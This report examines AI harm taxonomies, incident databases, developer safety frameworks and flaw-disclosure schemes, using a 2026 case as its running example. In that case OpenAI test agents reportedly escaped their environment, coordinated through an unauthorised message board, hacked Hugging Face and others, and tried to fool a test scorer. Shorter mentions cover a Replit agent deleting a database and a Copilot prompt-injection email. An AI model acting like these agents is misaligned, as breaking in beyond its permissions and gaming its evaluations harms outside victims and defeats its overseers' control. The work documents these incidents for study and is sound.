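*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for chatbots, lists twelve categories. They are narrower because someone has to write test questions for each one. Four cover crime: violent, nonviolent and sex-related offences, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, sexual content, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

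MLCommons, a non-profit best known for measuring how fast computers run AI, developed the test with another non-profit, the AI Verify Foundation. Anyone could join the working group, and its members, mostly researchers and engineers, chose the hazards by consensus. The paper's long author list includes staff of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, and one person from the European Commission's AI Office. It includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies whose agents caused trouble in 2026, so neither appears to have helped choose the hazards.

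The test sends a chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. A set of specially trained language models labels each answer as violating the standard or not, and people check a small share of the labels. MLCommons uses 12,000 private prompts per language for the official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice.

The grade mostly depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference system. Suppose the reference system gives violating answers to 2% of the private prompts, which is 240 answers. A chatbot that gives more than 720 is "Poor", 361 to 720 is "Fair", 120 to 360 is "Good", and fewer than 120 is "Very Good". "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of under 0.1% of all answers, which here allows at most 11. A "Very Good" chatbot can therefore have given more than a hundred violating answers. If MLCommons changed to a safer reference system,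 the same chatbot could drop a grade.

Several frontier models earned ratings of "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). All the models tested did worse when the prompts included attempts to bypass their safeguards. MLCommons has a draft benchmark for such attempts, but it focuses on open-weight models and the results don't name them, so a buyer can't use it to compare developers.

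These grades also don't show that developers themselves use the categories, because MLCommons can test any publicly available chatbot, whether or not its developer sorts risks the same way.

Version 1.0's biggest omissions follow from its format. It examines one text prompt and one reply at a time, so it excludes bias and harms that build up over a conversation. It also doesn't cover AI agents that act on their own. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) quotes Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, as saying the test is about "AI product safety", meaning hazards to users or from users. The Hugging Face breach involved neither, so OpenAI's agents could have earned an excellent grade in all twelve categories and still broken in.

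### Starting from the person harmed

AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, has a harm taxonomy meant to help members of the public and campaign groups identify and report harms. Its developers thought existing schemes were often narrow or unclear and mainly served practitioners and governments. They combined earlier taxonomies with the repository's own cases, revised the result with experts, and had crowdworkers try it out.

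This changes what a person needs to know before filling in the form. In the pharmacy case, the father of the hospitalized child knows that the child was physically injured. He probably doesn't know whether the model's invented dose resulted from its training, its instructions or a missing document. A coder using the MIT domains would have to choose between false information, lack of reliability and overreliance, all of which are reasonable.

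Hugging Face was in a similar position on 16 July. It could already describe the harm, including access to internal data and credentials, but it thought the attacker was a malicious outsider. A record organised around the victim would have been mostly right on the first day, while one organised around the cause would have been wrong until OpenAI came forward. The drawback of organising records around the victim is that the victim can rarely explain how the agents got out.

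### Coding the Hugging Face breach

The breach is a hard test for the MIT scheme, even now that the facts are fairly well known. Slattery and colleagues told their coders to follow the wording of the source and, for domains, to choose the single most relevant category. Two people who follow those rules could still fill in the form differently:

| Question | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
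| Entity | AI, because the agents chose to attack | Human, because OpenAI ran the test with weakened safeguards and let it resume |
| Intent | Intentional, because the agents broke in to pursue a goal | Unintentional, because OpenAI did not expect a break-in |
| Timing | Before deployment, because the agents were working in an internal test | "Other", if one of the models already had outside users |
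| Subdomain | 7.1, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | 7.6, multi-agent risks |

The choice of entity largely decides the intent, because the coder judges intent by that entity's goal. The first coder has the stronger case. METR found agents that had acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their tasks, and the rule about wording also supports the first coder, since the source describes the agents as acting. But Slattery and colleagues warn that this rule can mislead. Authors who hold developers responsible for a biased model may still write that "the model generates" something, and the coder then records AI as the cause.

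The MIT group classifies timing as before or after deployment, which it defines as use by end users rather than only by developers. By that definition, OpenAI's research prototype had not been deployed, although it was running on the live internet and damaging another company. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If it was already available to customers, the event involved models from both stages and counts as "other" under the rules.

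The subdomain is the least certain part of the classification. Subdomain 7.1 explicitly includes reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well, and the agents were attempting something close to this when they looked for the scorer. But 7.6 is also hard to dismiss, because about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have. Another coder might choose 7.2, dangerous capabilities, because the agents were skilled hackers. It would be difficult to prove any of these choices wrong from the definitions alone.

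If two coders agree on each of the four questions 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce the same complete code only 41% of the time. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is very small, and severity is a different judgement from cause, but the reviewers had the same reports and instructions.

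The repository would not have recorded the breach because it collects published categories of risk, not events. The MIT group's separate tracker applies those categories to public incident reports. Anyone can read the results, and the tracker has no deadline. A coder working from Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July would probably have chosen cyberattacks by malicious actors, but 7.1 would have been the better choice after OpenAI's announcement five days later. The code for cyberattacks is also inconsistent. It is 4.2 in the paper but 4.3 in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.2 means fraud, so a spreadsheet that stored only the number could mislabel a cyberattack as fraud.

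If the first coder is right, the July breach was an intentional act by an AI before deployment. The taxonomy has a category for such acts, but they made up fewer than 2% of the risks in the 65-document edition. The most common category, at 18%, was deliberate human misuse of AI after deployment.

### One danger in three safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks use far fewer categories, but each has greater consequences because reaching a threshold can delay a release. The early OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks had similar categories. Ai2 lists OpenAI's as cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and Anthropic's as misuse, CBRN, cyber, and autonomy and replication. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, which made the two lists even more similar.

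Help with biological weapons appears in all three major frameworks, so it is a good place to check whether similar headings mean similar rules. The companies revise these documents often, and some of the 2025 wording is already out of date, but the versions from that year were in force at about the same time:

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
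|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | CBRN-3 | High, for biological and chemical capability | CBRN uplift 1 |
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help achieves | They can make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | They can create a known biological or chemical threat | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios |
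| What the company must do | Apply its ASL-3 standards for deployment and security | Have sufficient safeguards before release, and stronger security | Review a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before release |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the person a model might help in nearly the same way, but Anthropic's threshold includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's is about creating the threat. A model that was very useful in the laboratory but useless afterwards might reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's. Google DeepMind describes the person by resources instead of education, so whether a well-funded group with no scientists or a biology graduate with no money fits the description depends on the framework.

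The companies also measure risk differently. Suppose that 2 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task without help and 6 in 100 complete it with a model. OpenAI would have to decide whether this is "meaningful" assistance compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic whether the model helps "significantly". Google DeepMind would have to estimate expected harm. That also depends on how many people would try and how much damage each could do, which the experiment doesn't measure. All three companies could accept the same result and reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake.

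Applying the safeguards tied to a threshold doesn't prove that a model has reached it. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had established whether the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent that July, treating it as High without definite evidence. A chart with a tick beside each company for "biological safeguards active" would be accurate, but readers would almost certainly infer too much from it.

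### Common labels and common measurements

A common taxonomy would therefore make developers only partly comparable. If all three companies filed these levels under the MIT heading for weapons and mass harm, a reader could find the relevant passages much faster but still couldn't tell which company had the strictest rule. Slattery and colleagues say that their framework offers no criteria for deciding when a system poses a risk, although they think such criteria require a shared understanding of the risks.

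Within its narrow scope, AILuminate makes chatbots comparable because every chatbot answers the same prompts and the same evaluator marks the answers. The category names contribute very little. AILuminate's grade for "indiscriminate weapons" measures something different from the developers' thresholds. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen but always refuses would do well on AILuminate, yet it could be over OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns capability. Both results are useful, but putting them in one column because both mention weapons would be a bad mistake.

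An easier alternative is to let everyone keep their own categories and publish a mapping between them. This already works for some purposes. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how researchers at MIT and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, sorted more than 1,000 governance documents into several taxonomies, alongside the collection's existing one. This made the documents searchable without anyone having to rewrite them. A mapping is probably enough for finding documents or seeing which risks they neglect, and it avoids the long negotiation that a single official taxonomy would need.

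The mapping works less well for counting. Every AILuminate prompt about indiscriminate weapons fits the MIT subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but that subdomain also contains hacking, so someone converting MIT records into AILuminate categories would have to reread each one. "Specialised advice" is harder to map, since a bad answer about medicine could be false information, overreliance or unreliability in the MIT scheme. Someone also has to maintain the mapping, as the swapped numbers for fraud and cyberattacks show.

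AI developers could best coordinate on thresholds by sharing measurements. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran the same laboratory study and published the raw results, a reader could apply each company's rule to each company's model, and the different names for the thresholds would hardly matter. However, detailed results on biological weapons could help people who want to build them. The companies would probably have to limit access to a restricted group, which would need members, rules and someone to run it.

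## Public incident databases and how they sort the same events

Two public databases record AI incidents mainly from news reports, so they don't need developers' cooperation. Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which he helped found, now runs it. The OECD runs the other, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). People edit AIID, while language models write and sort the records in AIM. AIID has one record of the Hugging Face breach, and AIM has at least eleven.

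### How a news report becomes a record

Anyone can send a report to AIID. An editor decides whether to accept it, and whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, an average of between four and five reports per incident. Matching reports to incidents takes judgement. For example, when a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline had 54 workers treated and another had 24 sent to hospital. An editor has to recognise that both describe the same accident.

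Russo and colleagues built software that compares the text of a new report with every existing incident and ranks the likely matches. The editor would still choose the match. Using full descriptions as well as titles improved the software's ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points.

AIM starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the next steps:

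1. A small language model discards clusters that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models label each article separately, and the most common label wins. A cluster first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe hazards.
3. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as harm type and country, using three articles from different high-ranking outlets.
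4. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM gets a new record.

These steps include no human check, and the OECD warns that it does not verify the articles. All the language models it names come from OpenAI, so if AIM still used them in July 2026, OpenAI's models classified the news about OpenAI's breach.

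The OECD's software adds articles to a record for four days after the event first appears. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This is a serious weakness for any case that takes weeks to investigate, because the model also writes the summary when it creates the record. AIID's editors, by contrast, can keep adding to their records.

### One record and eleven

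The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) collects twelve reports on the breach: eight from the press, three from the two companies and one from independent researchers. The editor, Daniel Atherton, inferred the date of 11 July from Hugging Face's statement that the intrusion happened over a weekend. His notes cover the story until 25 September.

Even this record is incomplete. Its twelve reports do not include METR's August analysis, and its summary mentions that the models reached the test's solutions but omits that they were trying to fool a scorer. The record lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties, but one of its press reports concerns a customer of a second company, Modal Labs.

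AIM's eleven records are dated from 21 July to 6 September. The earliest, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated the day of OpenAI's announcement. Five days later, the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dated the breach to 22 July, nine days after it ended. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) identifies the AI system as ChatGPT. By late August, the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the breach to a new feature of OpenAI's coding software.

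Merging all eleven records wouldn't fix the problem, because several also cover other events and would have to be split first. Among the OECD's records, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the breach with incidents at Meta and Anthropic. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds a separate case in which agents posted more than 18,000 messages on a programming site. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is mainly about the company's response.

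Both databases have public records of the breach, but neither was quick enough to warn other developers. AIID created its record on 22 July, according to the editor's note in the automatically translated Japanese edition, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026). AIM processes events one to four days old, so its first record probably appeared between 22 and 25 July. Hugging Face had published its own account on 16 July, so a developer that followed the company's announcements would have known nearly a week earlier. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) classifies the event as an incident with economic or property harm and reputational harm, while AIID's record lists no harm category.

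### Alleged harm and near misses

The databases also define an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues quote both definitions, and the differences are easiest to see phrase by phrase:

| | AIID | AIM, using the OECD definition |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An "event" | An "event, circumstance or series of events" |
| Certainty of harm | "Alleged harm" | The AI system "leads to" harm |
| Part played by AI | "Implicated" | "Directly or indirectly", through "development, use or malfunction" |
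| Near misses | "Near harm" counts | Not an incident, but possibly a hazard |
| What can suffer harm | People, property or the environment | Health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |

The word "alleged" in AIID's definition lets its editors record a case before a court or company has confirmed it. The OECD's definition has no such word, but AIM relies on the same kind of press coverage and doesn't check it. Both databases contain allegations, but AIID labels them more clearly. AIID's record of the breach repeatedly uses words such as "reportedly", while AIM states the wrong date, 22 July, as fact.

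In the pharmacy case, the father checking the packet and stopping would count as an incident in AIID and at most a hazard in AIM. If the chatbot could give a dangerous dose but had not yet done so, that could still be a hazard in AIM, but in AIID it would be an "issue", which is excluded from the incident count. AIM's hazards therefore include both narrow escapes and dangers that have not yet led to any event. Counting them with AIM's incidents gives a broader total than AIID's, and leaving them out gives a narrower one.

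A third collection, AIAAIC's, also includes potential harm, but its definition requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public". A slow decline in the quality of medical advice might fit the OECD's "circumstance" but not AIAAIC's definition.

### Sorting by harm and by cause

CSET designed its AI Harm Framework to make harm records comparable. An event counts as AI harm only if an entity experiences harm or potential harm that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Coders then separate harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, such as physical injury or financial loss. Intangible harm can't be directly observed or has no physical effect, such as a violation of privacy.

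Hugging Face is clearly an affected entity, and its log links the agents' behaviour to the intrusion. If it paid staff to repair systems and replace credentials, it could use its accounts to verify a tangible financial loss. A user's loss of privacy would be intangible even if the user could prove that an agent had read a private file. CSET expects each user of its framework to specify the categories in more detail and document the choices, so two databases could both use the framework and still need a table to convert between their categories.

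CSET's version for AIID has 70 criteria. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy has 18 criteria and sorts incidents by cause. Coders record what the AI system was for, which technology it used and which technical failure produced the bad result. For example, a face recognition system might use a neural network and fail because its training data did not represent the people it later had to identify. Coders mark each label "known" or "potential", depending on the evidence.

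Those two words would have been useful in July, when a coder could have entered the theft of test answers as a potential cause, then replaced it after METR's analysis. The main GMF fields, however, have no obvious place for OpenAI's failure to pass its May warnings to the right managers. A purely technical classification would leave out this organisational cause, which is the part of the case that other companies could most easily learn from.

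The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *List of taxonomies* also includes the MIT scheme, and contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. Filtering AIID by a CSET category therefore shows only the matching cases that someone has coded, and the number of results may depend more on how much time volunteers had than on how often the harm occurs.

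### How often coders agree

The best measurement of agreement covers only incidents involving children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 of these incidents, 1,143 of them from AIM. Two researchers coded each case independently, and the team compared their answers on a random sample of 150 before resolving differences.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches that occur by chance. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If two coders differ on 20% of cases, and would differ on 74% if their labels were assigned at random, alpha is 1 − 20/74, or about 0.73. By convention, researchers want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones.

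Jiao and colleagues reported agreement between coders of 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. A yes-or-no judgement about plausible worst-case harm scored 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two coders. The coders had most trouble with contested boundaries, such as improper versus malicious use. They had a detailed codebook and a fairly uniform set of cases, so agreement across every kind of AI incident could easily be lower. Agreement was slightly higher for categories of harm than for the way the system failed, which gives slight support to taxonomies of harm over taxonomies of cause.

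### The OECD's common form

Perset and colleagues tried to create a single incident reporting form for governments and other organisations. They took 88 possible criteria from AIM, AIID, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an international portal for product recalls. Ten of the criteria they kept appeared in at least three of the four sources, and another 19 filled important gaps.

Only seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory:

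- title
- description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from hazard to disaster
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and its developer are optional. So are the system's autonomy, the number of people or organisations affected, any interaction between several AI systems, and the steps to reproduce the event.

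This would have suited Hugging Face on 16 July, when it could describe the harm but not identify the agents. But a report with no date, system or developer is hard to match with another report of the same event, and AIM's eleven records show what can happen when software relies on similar wording to match reports. Perset and colleagues allow each organisation to make more fields mandatory. The first addition should be an approximate date, which even a victim who knows nothing about the attacker can usually supply.

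So far, the OECD is the clearest adopter. AIM fills in some of the fields automatically, and the OECD is developing a way for the public to submit reports using the form. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the form, which does not commit them to using it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits the framework with starting work on incident standards at the European standards body ETSI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Those standards could eventually spread the form further than AIM does.

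### What counts as one incident

Even with a common form, people reporting incidents need a rule for how many to fill in. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking when one incident begins and ends and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times.

Counts for the Hugging Face breach vary widely depending on what is counted. It was one breach, but it affected at least five services, counting the four others where agents entered accounts. About 700 agents took part. They carried out about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune. AIID's editor also notes nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created for the attack.

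AIID generally gives each event one record. For example, it has one record for a September case in which OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites 53 times. It groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives a coordinated campaign one record no matter how many articles, victims or files it involves.

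To see how much the choice matters, suppose that ten ordinary incidents happen every month, each with one agent, one victim and one database record. The next table adds the Hugging Face breach:

| Unit of counting | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Affected service | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Participating agent | 10 | 710 | 10 | 10 |
| AIM record | 10 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

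July looks 10% worse than June by number of events, 50% worse by number of affected services, and 71 times as bad by number of agents. The last row is also misleading because AIM dated six of its records to July, four to August and one to September, which makes one July breach look like a bad summer followed by a gradual recovery.

A count of agents can also hide changes in ordinary incidents. If those doubled to 20 in August, the count would still fall from 710 to 20. A count of events, by contrast, doesn't show how large each event was. If better monitoring limited a similar breach next year to seven agents, the number of events would stay the same even though the developer had made real progress.

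The sensible compromise is to count events and record the numbers of victims and agents in separate fields. An insurer could then total the victims, and an engineer could track the number of agents. The OECD form has an optional field for the number of affected parties but none for the number of agents.

Even deciding what counts as one event can be hard. OpenAI's agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials twice in May. Under the OECD's "series of events" wording, a coder could count those two uses and the later event as one incident or three. The coder should decide based on evidence that they are connected, so the count may have to change after an investigation.

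Harm spread across many people is even harder for incident databases to record. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives 5,000 customers slightly wrong doses and none of them goes to hospital. There may be no news story until a researcher finds the pattern, and then there may be only one. A database that counts events would give all 5,000 wrong doses the same weight as an injury to a single child.

### From counts to rates

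Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found an extreme example in AIID. Their search for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it returned two records from 2024 and 12 from 2025. They estimated that those records described two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

The number of records grew sixfold, while estimated harms grew at least five thousandfold. Of the 2025 records, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three combined many cases, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The jump in estimated harms almost certainly comes from the combined records, so it partly reflects what organisations chose to publish in 2025.

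Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a precise question. Using their SORT template (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe), the analyst asks how many risk events happen in a given period among particular subjects with a particular opportunity for harm. In the self-harm study, the subjects were conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity arose when a user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

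The analyst estimates both the amount of harm and the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. Suppose harms rise from 100 to 300 in a year while relevant conversations rise from one million to six million. The rate falls from 100 to 50 harms per million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues use a separate scheme to classify such trends, and they would call this one "mitigating", although the number of harms has tripled. If conversations had only doubled, the rate would have risen to 150 per million and the trend would be "escalating". When exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" if the rate rises and "receding" if the rate falls.

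When direct measurements are missing, analysts can combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, Mengesha and colleagues tell analysts to give no estimate. A guess that uncertain could support almost any policy, though having no estimate may frustrate a minister who wants a number.

A useful SORT question for agents might be: of the internal tests each quarter that give agents a route to the internet, in how many does an agent enter an outsider's system? The databases provide a minimum count of break-ins, but only the developers know how many such tests they run. Publishing the number of tests would reveal little about a model's design and would help outsiders distinguish a company with dangerous agents from one that simply tests more.

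### A registry built for agents

General databases often leave out facts that an agent's developer would want, such as which tools the agent could use. Kumar and colleagues, at the software company Anaconda, built the Agent Incident Registry to collect such facts. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

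Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and an exact quotation that establishes the event. The registry also requires fields for the agent's role, its autonomy, its tools, how the event started and what happened to any safeguards. If the source doesn't cover a field, the coder marks it as missing. There was so little public evidence about safeguards that Kumar and colleagues left that field out of their statistics, though another developer would badly need to know which safeguard failed.

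The registry also separates realised harm from a demonstrated weakness. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, which counts as realised harm. The malicious email that could extract data from Microsoft's Copilot counts as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer. Under the OECD's definitions, the Replit deletion would be an incident and the Copilot email a hazard.

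Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm, but the share depends heavily on who made the event public:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The last two groups contain 285 records and only five cases of realised harm. If researchers published another 285 like them, the overall share of records with realised harm would fall from 38% to about 24%, although no agent had become safer. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

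They also don't report a score for agreement between coders. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so a high score would have been weak evidence that the labels were reliable. Omitting the score was more careful than publishing an impressive one, but the reliability of the labels is still unknown.

### What press reports can support

A well-sourced record can prove that a kind of failure has happened at least once. After July 2026, for example, nobody could reasonably claim that agents had never coordinated an attack on another company. A collection of records can also suggest test cases and help developers find gaps in existing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a safety test of 1,054 cases that are all triggered by an attacker, and their registry includes 92 safety failures of a kind the test leaves out because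 no attacker was involved.

Press reports are much weaker evidence about frequency. Mengesha and colleagues note that press reports favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow or widespread harm. Reports can still show a trend if their bias stays the same from year to year, but this bias probably changed in the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face breach gave reporters a reason to look for runaway agents, so they could have covered a small escape in August that would have gone unnoticed in May.

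Incident counts are an unreliable way to rank developers. Anthropic added cases to the public record by reviewing its old transcripts, and a rival that never did such a review would have fewer recorded incidents.

Measuring incidents as a share of news coverage removes some of these problems but adds another, because the share also depends on how much other AI news is published. On its front page, the OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If incident stories rise from 100 to 150 while all AI stories rise from 10,000 to 20,000, the share drops from 1% to 0.75%. A falling share could therefore reflect a busy year for product launches.

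McGregor wanted companies and governments to contribute their own records to a network of databases. He concedes that this has not happened as he hoped, largely because companies fear lawsuits. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. That could improve each company's products, but it would not put the missing cases into AIID. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they already have decades of experience coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities.

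## Reporting a flaw that affects several developers' models

Software companies have had decades to work out how to handle a flaw that appears in several companies' products. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker about the flaw privately, the maker gets some time to repair it, and then one or both publish it. A public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each published flaw a number, so a hospital and its software supplier can be sure they are discussing the same one.

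### How a software flaw gets its number

The CVE Program authorises many organisations to assign CVE numbers. Many are software makers that cover only their own products, but others are open-source projects, research teams and national cybersecurity response teams. OpenAI assigns numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders report in its products (OpenAI, 2025).

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out the procedure:

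1. The finder first approaches the organisation whose remit fits best, usually the product's maker.
2. That organisation decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability.
3. If it does, the organisation assigns a number. Once it has made the number public, it has 72 hours to publish the full record.
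4. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body reviews the case. If that body finds a vulnerability, it has up to 72 hours to get another organisation to assign the number.

A maker therefore can't keep a public flaw out of the catalogue by ignoring the request.

When several products contain the same faulty code, they share one number. If they don't share code, or nobody is sure, each product should get its own. A software maker that finds a flaw in someone else's component must notify the component's maker and let it assign the number first, if that company takes part in the programme.

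People who find a flaw often don't know every product that contains the faulty component, so they can ask a coordinator for help. One of the oldest coordinators is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs a platform called VINCE for this work. Its staff review the report, contact the affected vendors and arrange when to publish. Agreeing on a date matters because a vendor that publishes early can expose its competitors' customers before they have a fix.

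### The funding scare of 2025

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE Program under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2025, MITRE warned that the government might not renew the contract. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the $57.8 million contract was due to expire that week, and CISA used an option to extend it by 11 months. CISA says there was "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration that it resolved in time.

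Even by CISA's account, one agency's paperwork had nearly caused trouble for a worldwide catalogue. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organisations were already forming to replace it. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* describes CISA and members of the CVE board arguing over the programme's future later that year. The board heard in January 2026 that there would be no new gap in March, but CISA was still the sole sponsor that spring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

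Having many organisations assign numbers helps if one of them is slow, but not if the central list goes offline. Rival lists would solve that problem, but the same flaw could then get two numbers. For an AI catalogue, one list with several funders would probably be safer than several lists with one funder each.

### A report for flaws that aren't security holes

The CVE Program does not exclude AI. The weakness that OpenAI's agents exploited in JFrog's software was the kind of flaw that CVE numbers identify. But the programme tells its members not to treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. That would rule out a model telling a parent the wrong dose of medicine, because the error doesn't give anyone access to a system.

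*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed a wider category, the "flaw", for unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the design. The wrong dose fits that definition if the developer has said the model should give accurate medical information. If the developer has said nothing about medicine, it could argue that the answer was outside the model's scope.

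A year later, 34 authors proposed a full reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its three main parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: a standard report, disclosure programmes that protect researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to everyone affected.

Suppose a pharmacist asks three companies' models, A, B and C, for a child's dose of a common fever medicine. Each model usually answers correctly but sometimes gives four times the right amount. She asks each one 200 times and fills in the report:

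| Field | What the pharmacist enters |
|---|---|
| System | The three models and their exact versions |
| Timestamps | When she ran the tests |
| Description | The model sometimes gives a child's dose four times too high |
| How to reproduce it | The exact question, asked in a new conversation each time |
| Frequency | 12 wrong answers from A, 4 from B and 1 from C, out of 200 each |
| Policy violated | Each company's rule on medical advice, if it has one |
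| Tags | Health, children, false information and the models' names |

The frequency field is the biggest difference from an ordinary software report. Model B is wrong 2% of the time, so an engineer who asks the question 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing only correct answers. The engineer might then close the report because the flaw "could not be reproduced". The engineer would need to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. For model C the figure is about 600, but the pharmacist estimated that model's error rate from a single wrong answer.

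A later version of the form asks for more information. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that a model's name is often not enough to locate a problem, because a company may offer the same model in several versions and modes, through its own website and inside other companies' products. Academic researchers wanted finders to rate severity separately for one person and for society, since a subtle error can look minor until it reaches millions of people.

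Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted detail. Existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The FLARE-AI form requires six and offers up to 30, and it shows only the questions that apply to the case.

### Safe harbour

The pharmacist has now sent 600 near-identical questions to three companies, perhaps with a small program. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may forbid "automatic data collection", so a cautious person might not run the test at all. They propose a safe harbour in which a developer would promise not to take legal action against her unless there is evidence that she broke its published rules for testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds protection from punitive account bans and describes rules that would require her to avoid harming users, protect their privacy and report her findings responsibly.

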